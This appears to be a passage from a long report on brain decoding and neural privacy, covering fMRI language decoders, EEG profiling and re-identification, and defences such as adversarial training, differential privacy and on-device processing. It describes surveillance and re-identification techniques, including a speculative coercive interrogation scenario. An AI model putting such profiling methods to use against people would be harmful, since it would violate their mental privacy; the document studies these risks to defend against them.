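The method has since worked on people whose brains differ more from those of the reference volunteers. Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, transferred decoders from healthy volunteers to two people with aphasia, a language disorder. One of them had severe difficulty producing and understanding language. After an hour of silent films and three hours of stories, the decoders recovered the gist of new films and stories. A 2026 preprint, *Decoding concept representations in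 aphasia after stroke*, extends this to things participants with aphasia imagined.

### How little data might be enough

In a follow-up published in September 2026, Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, transferred the encoding model rather than the whole decoder. It amounts to multiplying two matrices:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_R\,\gamma$$

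Here $\beta_R$ predicts the reference participants' responses from the features of a text, and $\gamma$ predicts the new person's responses from those of the reference participants. Their product predicts how the new person's brain will respond to any text, including text they have never heard.

The study had four volunteers. With 24 minutes of story data from the new person, the borrowed model reproduced most of the detail in a map of meanings based on 5 hours of that person's data. With 20 minutes of silent-film data, it reproduced many of the details. To check this, the researchers used both the borrowed model and the full model, which was based on the 5 hours of data, to list the 20 words, out of 10,470, that should activate a given voxel most. The two lists overlapped by more than 10% at best, compared with 0.19% by chance.

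These are maps and not transcripts, so the study doesn't establish that 20 minutes is enough to decode language. The maps improved when the researchers added more reference participants or more data from each one, although the gains diminished. This finding is more worrying for privacy, because a short recording could become more revealing as other people volunteer for scans, without any more data from the person recorded.

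Other groups are also trying to reduce how much data each new person must provide. *Cross-Subject Semantic Decoding with Shared-Space Alignment for Generalized Neural Representation Learning* (2026) maps different people's responses into a common space to minimize adaptation to each person. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) describes an fMRI decoder that shares nearly all its components across people and languages. It still needs some recordings of each person to learn a separate projection for them.

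The most useful data for decoding a person's brain activity are still that person's own. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting more data from each participant improved decoding more than adding participants did. The study had only eight participants, with 13.5 hours of data from each, and the result might differ with hundreds.

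Image decoders have gone further. *ZEBRA* (2025) reconstructs pictures that a new person is looking at, without any earlier scans of that person, by separating fMRI signals that reflect the picture from those that reflect whose brain it is. Its results are competitive with those of some decoders tuned to the individual. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) tackles the same task across different scanners and experiments. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) also avoids retraining for each new person, by inferring how their brain responds from examples supplied at the time of use.

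| Study | Recordings of the new person before decoding | What the method recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues (2023) | About 16 hours of stories | The gist of a story, as text |
| Tang and Huth (2024) | 70 minutes of stories or silent films | The gist of a story, less accurately |
| Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) | 1 hour of silent films and 3 hours of stories | The gist of films and stories, in people with aphasia |
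| Tang and Huth (2026) | 24 minutes of stories or 20 minutes of silent films | A map of where the brain represents meanings, not text |
| *ZEBRA* (2025) | None | The picture that the person is looking at |

fMRI decoders no longer need many hours of training data from the person being decoded. Language decoders must still be adapted to each person using a recording of their brain activity, but the recording can be short and doesn't have to involve any language.

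### Whether people can still resist

Decoders have also improved since the resistance test. Antonello and colleagues raised the decoder's average score across three people from 16.0 to 23.0 standard deviations above chance, using recordings that were already public. They used a larger language model to predict brain responses. They also ran the decoder up to 50 times, each time leaving one story out of the training data, then searched for the text closest in meaning to all the outputs. This averages out mistakes that appear in only a few runs.

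Better encoding models would probably improve decoding further. Antonello and colleagues estimate that an ideal encoding model would extract at least 2.7 more bits of information from each brain image. Each bit halves the number of candidate texts, so 2.7 bits would leave less than a sixth of them.

They did not report a new resistance test on this stronger decoder. They cite the earlier finding that people can block decoding by thinking about something else, and call for continued evaluation as algorithms improve. Tang and Huth did not report a resistance test in their 2024 paper either. In the university's announcement of the journal version, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, Airhart (2025) repeats that resistance makes the results unusable but gives no new figures. The evidence for resistance therefore comes from the original decoder, which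 was considerably weaker.

A decoder that handles noise better might recover the story from people who are thinking about animals, but only if their brain activity still carries a faint trace of it. They may barely process the story's meaning, which would leave nothing to recover. Researchers could also train a decoder on recordings of people who are resisting, so that it learns to separate the story from the animals. A convincing test would include such a decoder and would last long enough for the volunteers to get tired.

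### Ways of not cooperating

An open refusal is only one form of non-cooperation. Mecacci and Haselager (2017), in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, offer five criteria for judging whether anyone could use a brain-reading method in practice:

- **Accuracy** is how often the method identifies a mental state correctly.
- **Reliability** is how well its results hold up over time and across people.
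- **Informativity** is how relevant the results are to the user's purpose. Detecting that someone is thinking about a car is little help to an investigator who needs to know which car.
- **Concealability** is how far someone could use the method without the person's knowledge.
- **Enforceability** is how far someone could use it against the person's will.

Accuracy can depend on cooperation too. Mecacci and Haselager discuss an fMRI study that used participants' brain responses to pictures to classify them as having or not having paedophilia, and was correct for 95% of them. The participants with paedophilia had admitted it and cooperated fully. Mecacci and Haselager expect the method to do much worse on people who try to hide their preferences.

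They also rank situations by how much the person cooperates. In the most cooperative case, a volunteer follows every instruction and the researcher unexpectedly finds something, such as an undiagnosed illness. Next is the case where someone deliberately collects more than the person agreed to, for example through a cheap EEG headset sold for gaming. Then come people who are unconscious, or who are walking around unaware of any sensor. The least cooperative are people who know about the recording and try to sabotage it.

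Less cooperation generally means worse data, because it is hard to pick out one mental process in someone who isn't concentrating on a single task. Deceiving people can therefore be more effective than forcing them. Someone who misunderstands the purpose of a scan will lie still, watch a film and provide excellent data without having agreed to be decoded. So the need for cooperation is weak evidence that decoding requires consent.

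The simplest way to sabotage a recording is to move, and enough movement can make the entire recording useless. But Mecacci and Haselager note that an operator can usually spot this, because the recording is much noisier than other people's. Letting one's mind wander or doing the task badly is harder to detect. Research volunteers could also spoil a system's training data by pretending to cooperate while it is still in development, perhaps as a political protest.

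### Visible sensors, forced scans and old recordings

There are strong reasons to doubt that language could be decoded covertly. Nobody could scan a person with fMRI in secret, and volunteers have to lie still for the recordings to be usable. In reactions to the 2023 decoder collected by the Science Media Centre (2023), one expert cited the three participants and 16 hours of training, and concluded that there was probably "a very long way to go" before anyone needed to worry. Training time has since fallen to about one hour, but the scanner is still just as conspicuous.

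Decoding might not always require an MRI scanner. Huth told UT Austin News that he expected the same approach to work with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), a portable method that also tracks blood flow in the brain, though at lower resolution. A person would still notice the equipment, but could wear it in an office or an interview room.

An interrogator wouldn't need to hide the sensor from a prisoner who can't refuse a scan. The prisoner could resist only by moving or thinking about something else, and the interrogator could detect movement and punish it. Wandering thoughts are harder to detect, but the interrogator could partly check for them during alignment by showing the prisoner a known film. If the prisoner's brain activity never matches the film, the prisoner probably isn't watching. The interrogator could also mix familiar clips into later sessions as a further check.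 This scenario is speculative because researchers can't ethically test it on people under real threat.

Resistance could also backfire if the interrogator took the decoder's fluent but baseless output for a confession.

People wearing everyday devices can resist decoding only if they know it might be happening. An employee wearing a headset for fatigue monitoring has no reason to disrupt decoding by thinking of animals when a manager mentions redundancies. Even a suspicious employee could not keep this up for an eight-hour shift, and the employer could wait for a lapse. The employee's best protection is that EEG currently reveals so little language. Movement adds noise, but a company with months of recordings could discard the worst parts.

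A person has no chance to resist the decoding of an old recording. The stronger decoder built by Antonello and colleagues shows that better software can extract more from existing scans. It needed about 500 hours on an A100, a specialised AI chip, to decode a 15-minute scan. That is too slow for live monitoring, but the delay matters much less to someone with a stored recording and plenty of time.

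Most fMRI recordings from language research contain responses to stories and films that the researchers chose, so decoding them would reveal little new. They may be more useful for decoding later recordings of the same person. Functional alignment requires the new person and the reference participants to watch the same film, but it doesn't require a particular order. Someone who obtained an old scan of a person watching a known film could show that film to new volunteers years later and build the converter then.

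A change of equipment might not prevent this, since the recordings in the 2026 study by Tang and Huth came from three scanner models. It remains uncertain how well a converter would work after many years of changes in the person's brain.

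## Profiling a person without reading any thought

An old brain recording can reveal a good deal about someone even if no decoder can ever extract language from it. Neural profiling needs only a recording, often one made for another purpose, and similar recordings from people whose age, diagnosis or name is already known.

### Using one recording for a second purpose

Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, demonstrated this with EEG from 36 people who rested and then did mental arithmetic. The intended task was to tell from a short piece of EEG whether the person was resting or calculating. The procedure has four steps:

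1. Software cuts each recording into short windows.
2. It reduces each window to 17 numbers, called features. Most give the strength of the signal in a frequency band, or the ratio between two bands. The rest compare different parts of the head.
3. A classifier learns from labelled examples which features go with rest and which with arithmetic.
4. A second classifier receives the same 17 numbers with different labels, such as each person's gender.

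The second classifier needs no new recording and no further help from the volunteers, only a label for each of them.

The best classifier for the intended task had a balanced accuracy (which weights every category equally) of 78.8%, where guessing would score 50%. From the same features, other classifiers inferred gender with 85.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and placed people in one of three age groups with 78.9%, against 33%. They identified which of the 36 people the features came from with 69.2%, against 3%. The classifiers were therefore more accurate at inferring gender than at the intended task. Designers of wearable devices often have them transmit features like these instead of the raw EEG, assuming that this protects the wearer.

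The age and gender results are less reliable than they look. When Gomasta and colleagues split the same data into training and test sets differently, accuracy fell to 69.1% for gender and 32.2% for age, which is no better than guessing. Identification accuracy stayed at 71.8%.

A common flaw in such tests, putting windows from the same person in both the training and the test data, would produce a drop like this. A classifier that has learned to recognise a woman can get her gender and age right without having learned anything about how gender or age affects EEG. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) examines the same flaw in medical diagnosis, using recordings from 33 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people. To show that a classifier can profile strangers, researchers have to test it on people who were absent from its training data.

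### Recognising someone on another day

To identify a person, an attacker must already have a recording of them. Recognising them in a new session is hard because the electrodes sit slightly differently and the person may be more tired. *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER* (2026) reports that its EEG features identified people about 99% of the time within a single session. But *Extraction of brainprint by means of autoencoder with attention mechanism* cites earlier studies in which accuracy fell by 10% and 20% when the test recording came from a different session.

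Even so, identification across sessions can work well. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used a public dataset of 54 people who imagined making movements in two sessions each. Their attack uses the spatial covariance of the EEG, a table of how strongly the signals at each pair of electrodes rise and fall together. With 20 electrodes, the table contains 210 different numbers. A classifier trained on the first session identified the right person in 90.8% of the individual trials in the second, compared with 1.85% for guessing.

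MEG recordings can remain recognisable for longer. *Identifying individuals from their brain natural frequency fingerprints* matched 20 of 27 people across two sessions recorded up to 1,696 days (more than four and a half years) apart. When the researchers shuffled the identities at random, they never got more than two matches.

All these attackers knew that the person was on their list. Someone searching among strangers would also have to recognise when the right person isn't among them, which is harder.

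### Inferring illness and mood

The evidence on illness is mixed. The largest study, *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (2026), trained a model, SleepFM, on more than 585,000 hours of sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. From one night's sleep, the model predicted 130 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index is roughly the chance that the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two people falls ill sooner, so guessing would score 0.5. SleepFM scored 0.85 for dementia, 0.80 for heart failure and 0.79 for chronic kidney disease.

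These scores measure how well the model ranks people by risk, so 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of those it flags will develop dementia. Sleep laboratories also record breathing, heartbeat and muscle activity, and brain signals account for only part of the accuracy. Age may also account for some of it, since it raises the risk of many of these conditions. Still, an insurer would have little reason to care which signal the prediction came from.

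Mental health is harder to infer. *A Granularity-Aware EEG Feature Framework for Psychopathology Dimension Prediction* (2026) tested several types of classifier on EEG from people who were resting, watching films or looking at flickering patterns. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a person with a given trait above a person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best scores were between 0.62 and 0.66 for internalising problems such as anxiety and low mood, and between 0.53 and 0.55 for a general tendency towards mental illness. At 0.66, a classifier ranks about a third of pairs the wrong way round.

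*OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) tested large EEG models mainly on people they had not been trained on. Most models did better than chance across its tasks, but Parkinson's disease and emotional arousal were among the hardest things to detect. The emotion study that reported recognising people 99% of the time also found that markers of emotion in one dataset did not reappear in another, although the two datasets used different headsets and different material to provoke emotion. A headset company can therefore probably recognise its users much more reliably than it can detect their moods.

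### Why removing names is not enough

Researchers usually strip names from brain recordings before sharing them. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, asked specialists to rate how well this protects people across 34 types of brain data. They sorted the data into three classes:

- **Identifiable** data contain features that could easily lead to a name. Only unaltered structural MRI and CT scans fall into this class, because software can reconstruct a face from them and match it to photographs.
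- **Distinctive** data contain patterns that set one person apart from others, but don't by themselves reveal who that person is. This class has 20 types, including every form of EEG and MEG data that the experts rated.
- **Low-likelihood** data, the remaining 13 types, offer little chance of either.

The experts consider EEG and MEG recordings fairly safe to share because no large public collection links brain recordings to names, whereas most people have photographs of their faces online. Pernet and colleagues therefore object when papers describe matching one anonymous recording to another as "identifying" people.

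This is a fair point about open research data, but it is much less reassuring about a company whose customers register with their names and wear its headset every day, because that company owns the kind of reference collection that the experts say is missing. If someone takes part in an anonymous study of depression and later buys a headset, the company could obtain the study's data, match the recordings to its own, and learn that this named customer took part, and perhaps what the diagnosis was.

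Matching a scan to a person also gets harder as the pool of candidates grows. Pernet and colleagues cite a study by Jwa and colleagues (2024) that tried to match MRI scans, with the faces removed, to the right people. The attack succeeded 9.6% of the time with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. These rates are about 15, 52 and 260 times as high as guessing, so a scan is still informative in a large pool, and an attacker can combine it with other clues. An attacker who knows that the person works at a certain firm and is in their fifties may have only a few dozen candidates left.

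Shared datasets often include other clues to a person's identity, such as age, sex and clinical details, along with the recordings. A rare illness or an unusual brain can also reveal who someone is, but the experts excluded visibly abnormal brains from their ratings.

### How general-purpose models make a second use cheaper

A developer building a profiling classifier from scratch needs many labelled recordings and has to work out which features are informative. General-purpose EEG models, trained on recordings pooled from many studies, remove much of this work. One of these, LaBraM, was trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG from around twenty datasets, according to Muhaimin and Nagarajan.

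The trained model converts any new piece of EEG into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A developer can infer something new by training a small classifier on the embeddings, without changing the model. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, five general-purpose models used this way outperformed EEGConformer, a network built for the specific task.

Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tested what the embeddings of three such models reveal, mostly with EEG from 20 people. Given reference embeddings from all 20, an attacker matched new ones to the right person 95% of the time with BIOT, 76% with LaBraM and 47% with EEGPT, compared with 5% by guessing. The reference and test embeddings came from the same recording, which makes the task easier than recognising someone on another day. On sleep recordings from 13 people, the rate was only 20%.

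The embeddings also revealed how strong different brain rhythms were in people who were absent from the attacker's training data. Gomasta and colleagues used the same kind of information to infer gender and age. Rhythm strength is not private in the way a diagnosis is, and Tai does not claim to have inferred anyone's health.

An attacker may not need to train a new program for each model. Tai trained a program to recover rhythm strength from one model's embeddings, then used it on another model's. A simple linear conversion between the two sets of embeddings, learned by running the same EEG through both models, made this possible. It worked in all six directions between the three models, though less accurately than a program trained on the second model's own embeddings.

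### Who already holds brain recordings

Companies that sell headsets to the public hold some of this data. Yuste (2025), in *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns*, summarises a 2024 report by the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group that grew out of a panel of experts he led. The Foundation reviewed the user agreements of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. By his account, all 30 took full possession of users' data, and most allowed its sale to unspecified third parties. The agreements show what the companies may do, but not how many recordings anyone has sold or what a buyer has inferred from them.

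Yuste imagines advertisers who target people according to their moods or inner monologue, employers who use brain data in hiring, and insurers who use it to raise premiums. Current EEG decoders are far from recovering an inner monologue, but insurers don't need one, because a crude risk score would be enough to set a price.

Universities hold more detailed recordings from people with implants. The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech* describes J. Galen Buckwalter, who is paralysed and has 384 electrodes in his brain for a study at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The study aims to decode how his neurons signal his hands to grasp objects. But the implants record from five areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in making decisions and regulating emotion.

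Buckwalter can't access his own recordings. He has objected that the consent form gives Caltech "carte blanche", and the university told The Record that it was evaluating his concerns. The consent form can largely determine what happens to such data, and it differs from one university to another.

Solid evidence about workplaces is harder to find. Ienca mentions the monitoring of workers' vigilance but gives no figures for how many employers do it or how well it works. When a vendor advertises an accuracy figure, the details of the test matter more than the figure. High accuracy in a laboratory, on segments of recordings from people whose data was used to train the classifier, is weak evidence that it will work for new staff on a noisy factory floor.

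Published results for classifiers tested on people they weren't trained on may also underestimate what an employer could do. According to the emotion study, personalised models need data from the individual they will be used on. This is a drawback for a product that has to work immediately, but an employer could collect months of recordings from each worker and label them with shift times, mistakes and sick days. A classifier tuned to one worker in this way might detect changes that a general one would miss.

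### Training a model to remove private information

The obvious defence is to remove private information before the data leave the device. The simplest way is to add random noise to every feature, but this damages useful and private information alike. When Gomasta and colleagues tried it on their second division of the data, enough noise to cut identification accuracy from 71.8% to 59.4% raised accuracy in predicting age from 32.2% to 41.5%. Blanking out the eight most revealing features cut identification further, to 51.8%, but hardly affected predictions of gender. The features that revealed gender were mostly different from those that revealed age or identity, so there was no single set to delete that would hide all three.

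Adversarial training uses the attackers themselves to decide what to remove. In *NeuroPriv*, an encoder turns the 17 features into a new list of numbers. One classifier tries to do the intended task from that list, while three adversaries try to infer gender, age group and identity. The encoder learns to help the task classifier and hinder the adversaries:

$$\min_{\theta,\,h_T}\;\max_{h_G,\,h_A,\,h_I}\;\; L_T-\lambda_G L_G-\lambda_A L_A-\lambda_I L_I$$

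Here $\theta$ stands for the encoder's settings, $h_T$ for the task classifier and $L_T$ for its error. $L_G$, $L_A$ and $L_I$ are the errors of the adversaries $h_G$, $h_A$ and $h_I$. Each $\lambda$ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to confusing that adversary. Because of the minus signs, training the adversaries lowers their errors, while training the encoder raises them.

After training, Gomasta and colleagues discarded the adversaries and trained new attackers on the encoder's output.

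| What the classifier infers | Original features | After adversarial training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting or calculating (the intended task) | 78.8% | 78.1% | 50% |
| Gender | 85.8% | 56.3% | 50% |
| Age group | 78.9% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Which of 36 people | 69.2% | 20.6% | 2.8% |

Accuracy on the intended task fell by less than one percentage point. Identification accuracy fell much further but was still about seven times that of guessing. The test used a single dataset and no new sessions.

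A fair test of EEG anonymization must include new models trained to identify people from the anonymized recordings. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025) describes a program that rewrites sleep EEG to remove the sleeper's identity. An identification model trained on the original recordings failed completely on the rewritten ones, but models trained afresh on the rewritten recordings could still find identifying information. Their accuracy was only 21% to 24% lower than with the originals.

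A defence can also fail against attackers who use a different aspect of the signal. Muhaimin and Nagarajan designed a defence that uses no adversaries. People differ in their average covariance and in how their individual trials spread around that average, so the defence adjusts each person's EEG to make both match the group. On the 54-person dataset, the accuracy of their best covariance attacker fell from 90.8% to 9.9%. Accuracy on the intended task, identifying which movement a person was imagining, fell from 65.1% to 63.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the 2.1-point loss is about a seventh of the decoder's original advantage over guessing.

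Two attackers that don't rely on covariance did much better against the defence. One used only the signal strength at each electrode and identified 33.6% of trials. The other was a neural network that used the signal directly and identified 38.1%. An earlier defence by Meng and colleagues (2023) is instead weak against covariance attackers. In Muhaimin and Nagarajan's reproduction on a dataset of nine people, it cut a neural network's accuracy from 68.7% to 8.5% but left the best covariance attacker at 90.8%. Muhaimin and Nagarajan leave open whether one release can resist both kinds of attack.

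### Differential privacy

The defences above have only been shown to work against the attackers that somebody thought to try. Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that the released result would look nearly the same with or without any one record. Let $M$ be the randomised procedure that produces the release, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

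$$P[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, gives a stronger guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0$, every output would be equally likely with or without the record, so the output would reveal nothing about it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including the record can make an output at most $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer's recording is in an epilepsy dataset. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the release can raise that to at most 73%. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is over 99.99%, so the insurer could become practically certain. A product described as "differentially private" may therefore offer almost no protection if its maker chose a large $\varepsilon$.

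A standard way to meet the definition is to add noise with a scale of $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that changing one record could change the output. With EEG, this noise can be far larger than the signal. Muhaimin and Nagarajan applied the method to the covariance of each trial in the nine-person dataset, for which $\Delta$ was 44. Numbers in the covariance table were typically about 1/22 in size, so the noise was roughly a thousand times as large as the signal with $\varepsilon = 1$ and about a hundred times as large with $\varepsilon = 10$.

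| Nine people, four imagined movements | Best covariance attacker | Intended task |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.8% | 71.9% |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 10 | 21.7% to 34.2% | 29% to 36% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan's own defence | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 25% |

Differential privacy did worse on both counts here, but releasing every trial separately is close to the hardest case for it. A hospital that publishes an average over thousands of patients needs to add far less noise, because one patient barely changes the average.

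The guarantee also applied only to individual records, and in this test a record was a single trial. Each person contributed 288 trials per session, and the trials' privacy budgets add up, so $\varepsilon = 1$ for each trial allows $\varepsilon = 288$ for the whole session, which is no meaningful limit.

Developers can instead add the noise while training a model, to limit how much the model retains about any one training example. That doesn't stop a general-purpose model from producing revealing embeddings. Tai trained the small classifier at the end of the process this way, with $\varepsilon$ of 4 and 8, and the embeddings revealed essentially as much as before. The noise protected only the classifier's training examples and didn't change the model that produced the embeddings.

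### Four levels of protection

*Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into four levels of protection, according to how well they prevent someone from linking data or models to individuals.

| Level | How it protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| PS1: basic exposure control | Reduces direct access to the data | Permissions, local storage, removing names, most adversarial methods |
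| PS2: engineering isolation | Restricts what each part of the system can see | Processing near the user, secure hardware, federated learning (sharing model updates but not recordings) |
| PS3: statistical protection | Limits by calculation what a release can reveal | Differential privacy |
| PS4: strong cryptography | Computes on data that the server can't read | Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation |

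The levels rank methods by the kind of assurance they offer, which doesn't always match how well they perform in tests. In Muhaimin and Nagarajan's test, a defence with no formal guarantee gave better protection than differential privacy and also kept the data usable.

A high level can also apply to just one part of a system. With homomorphic encryption, a server can analyse a person's EEG without decrypting it, though this takes much more computation. But if the decrypted answer is "likely early dementia" and it goes to the person's employer, the encryption has not prevented the profiling. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that protecting the input does not control what others can infer from repeated answers, logs and long-term profiles.

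### Private facts that nobody thought to remove

Adversarial methods can only remove attributes that their designers have labelled. Sun and colleagues cite a method by Meng and colleagues (2024) that lowered the average accuracy of inferring three private attributes (identity, gender and experience with brain-computer interfaces) from 62.25% to 35.70% while leaving the main task largely unaffected. Sun and colleagues note that existing methods mostly cover attributes like these, and that nobody has a systematic way to test protection for emotions, intentions or cognitive states.

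Adversarial training penalises the encoder only for keeping private attributes that have a term in its formula. Suppose EEG carries an early sign of Parkinson's disease unrelated to age, gender or identity. No term penalises the encoder for keeping that sign, and training will preserve it if it helps with the intended task. The encoder might discard it by accident, but the designers couldn't check without knowing which of their volunteers would later develop the disease.

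Differential privacy has the advantage of not requiring anyone to specify which attributes to protect. It limits how much a person's whole record can influence a study's results, including facts that nobody yet knows how to extract. But it doesn't prevent general discoveries. If a differentially private study finds a new marker of dementia, an insurer can look for that marker in any recording it already has.

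People whose sleep was recorded years ago probably didn't expect that a recording of one night could help predict kidney disease. Margot Hanley, a researcher at Duke University, told The Record that within a decade someone might extract facts from today's recordings that are "unimaginable now". She also doubts that today's methods of removing identities will still work as computing advances.

A more cautious approach is to keep only what the task needs, instead of trying to list everything it doesn't. A fatigue monitor could delete the EEG and release a single yes-or-no answer each minute. Each answer would carry at most one bit of information, no matter what methods of analysis were developed later. But an eight-hour shift would produce 480 answers, and a year of these answers might show when someone began to sleep badly or started taking a new medicine.

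## Processing brain data only on the user's device

A fatigue monitor that releases one bit a minute still has to analyse the EEG somewhere. If the analysis runs on the maker's servers, the maker receives the whole recording, and the wearer has to trust the maker to keep only the bit. Processing the EEG only on the wearer's device avoids this because the maker never receives the recording.

Many consumer devices don't work this way. The Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech market atlas* describes brain wearables that rely on phone apps and cloud-based analytics. Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) reports that recordings from such devices cross national borders and that the companies reserve the right to use them for other purposes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) reports that 29 of the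 30 companies reviewed in the Neurorights Foundation's *Safeguarding Brain Data*, which Yuste summarised, appeared to set no meaningful limits on access to customers' neural data.

If brain data is processed only on the user's device, nobody can intercept the recordings in transit, and the company can't sell, lose or reuse them. Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out* describes a press investigation into a company whose headband had recorded professional athletes' EEG, including an allegation that the data may have been misused for military research. Whether or not the allegation is true, such misuse was possible only because the company held the recordings.

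Large collections of brain data also help attackers work out whether a model was trained on a particular person's data, which may reveal that person's diagnosis. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that sales of consumer brain data could make these attacks, known as membership inference, possible on a large scale.

Developers have practical reasons to use the cloud. *KeySense* (2026) describes a touchscreen keyboard that processes touches on the device but sends a compact query to a language model on a server. Its developers accept that a fully local version would offer complete offline privacy, but it would need a smaller model and extra engineering for different hardware. A server lets them run a larger model, update it quickly and keep its behaviour the same for every user. Brain-to-text developers face a similar choice, because the language model is usually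 the largest part of the system.

### What SYNAPSE keeps and what it sends

SYNAPSE, published in May 2026, is a useful test of local processing because its developers offer it explicitly as a safeguard against misuse. It describes a picture that someone is looking at, in five steps:

1. A neural network converts the EEG into 512 numbers.
2. A smaller network adjusts these numbers so that software can compare them with the numbers that represent each word in a fixed vocabulary. The software picks the 15 closest words.
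3. A filter looks the words up in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense links between ideas. It drops any word with no strong enough link to another candidate, unless the word was among the top five. On average, about 11 words remain.
4. The software adds up to five facts from ConceptNet, a guess at the main object, and the captions of two training pictures that produced similar EEG.
5. All of this goes into a prompt, which asks a language model for one sentence of 8 to 20 words.

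The first four steps take about half a second on a machine with roughly 8 GB of memory, so an ordinary laptop could run them.

Murhekar and Mishra acknowledge in their risk statement that others could repurpose a decoder like theirs for non-consensual monitoring or profiling. They offer two safeguards: decoding only what a person sees, and "strictly localizing all neural processing to the user's device". The second describes their system only if "neural processing" excludes the step in which a language model writes the sentence, because two of the four models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were outside services that received the whole prompt. They say elsewhere that such prompts may still contain information from the EEG, and they concede in their limitations section that full privacy depends on a local language model.

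SYNAPSE takes its first two steps from an earlier system, *SENSE* (Murhekar, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Murhekar, Liu and colleagues call the words that leave the device "non-sensitive". They argue that nobody could rebuild the EEG waveform from a list of words, which is surely right. They also argue that the words can't reveal a user's mental state, because all 1,210 words in the vocabulary come from captions of ordinary pictures. They support this second claim with reasoning alone and report no attempt to infer anything from the lists.

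The number of possible lists gives a rough ceiling on what one could reveal. Ignoring the order of the words, it is

$$\log_2 \binom{1210}{15} \approx 113 \text{ bits}$$

For comparison, 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Most of those 113 bits are probably noise, but if one person's EEG regularly produces the same wrong words, a provider might recognise that person by their errors. SENSE also sends each word's similarity score, which comes straight from the EEG and isn't needed to name the words. A proper test would be to train a classifier to identify people from the prompts, as Tai did with embeddings.

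Sending words is still better than sending the 512-number embedding, given how well Tai's attackers could match embeddings to people. But SYNAPSE also stores a table of embeddings, one for each of the volunteers' 7,959 training recordings, which it searches to find similar training pictures. A fully local product that kept this search would have to put a copy of the table on every customer's device, so protecting customers would mean distributing data about the volunteers. A developer could probably leave the table out, because removing the captions borrowed from those pictures made little difference on the main dataset.

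### How little meaning SYNAPSE recovers

At present, an outside provider would learn very little from these prompts. Murhekar and Mishra tested SYNAPSE on EEG from six people looking at pictures, with recordings from the same people in both the training and test data. About two of the 15 candidate words were correct (14.58% precision), and these covered 20.44% of the words SYNAPSE should have found (the recall). The filter, which can only remove words, raised precision to 16.92% but cut recall to 17.38%.

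The filter also keeps wrong words that are related to each other. For a photograph of a daisy, it kept words including "pizza", "mushroom", "pepperoni" and "cheese", and the language model wrote "A pizza with mushrooms and cheese on a white table."

Murhekar and Mishra had another language model rate the sentences from 1 to 5. Fluency averaged between 4.48 and 4.79. Adequacy, which measures how well a sentence conveys the meaning of the correct caption, averaged 1.35 to 1.37. A control prompt with one correct word and 14 random ones scored 1.06 to 1.09, so the EEG contributed something. On a second dataset with 1,654 kinds of object, adequacy was 1.0, the lowest possible score, even though the researchers had averaged four EEG recordings for each picture.

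If a decoder runs on the user's device but sends its text output to the provider, keeping the brain data local is reassuring only while the decoder is inaccurate. An accurate decoder would send the provider a description of what the user was looking at, which is the content that local processing was supposed to protect.

Using a local language model would reduce accuracy only slightly. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores on the main dataset. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the output shares with the correct caption.

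| Language model | SENSE prompt | SYNAPSE prompt | Control with mostly random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 31.7 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 31.5 | 32.3 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8 | 32.2 | 23.1 |

Anyone can download Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and run them on their own computer. With only the SENSE prompt, these models did much worse than the commercial ones, so developers had a reason to use the cloud. The extra context in SYNAPSE almost closed the gap. A seven-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up about 3.5 GB, which fits on a good phone.

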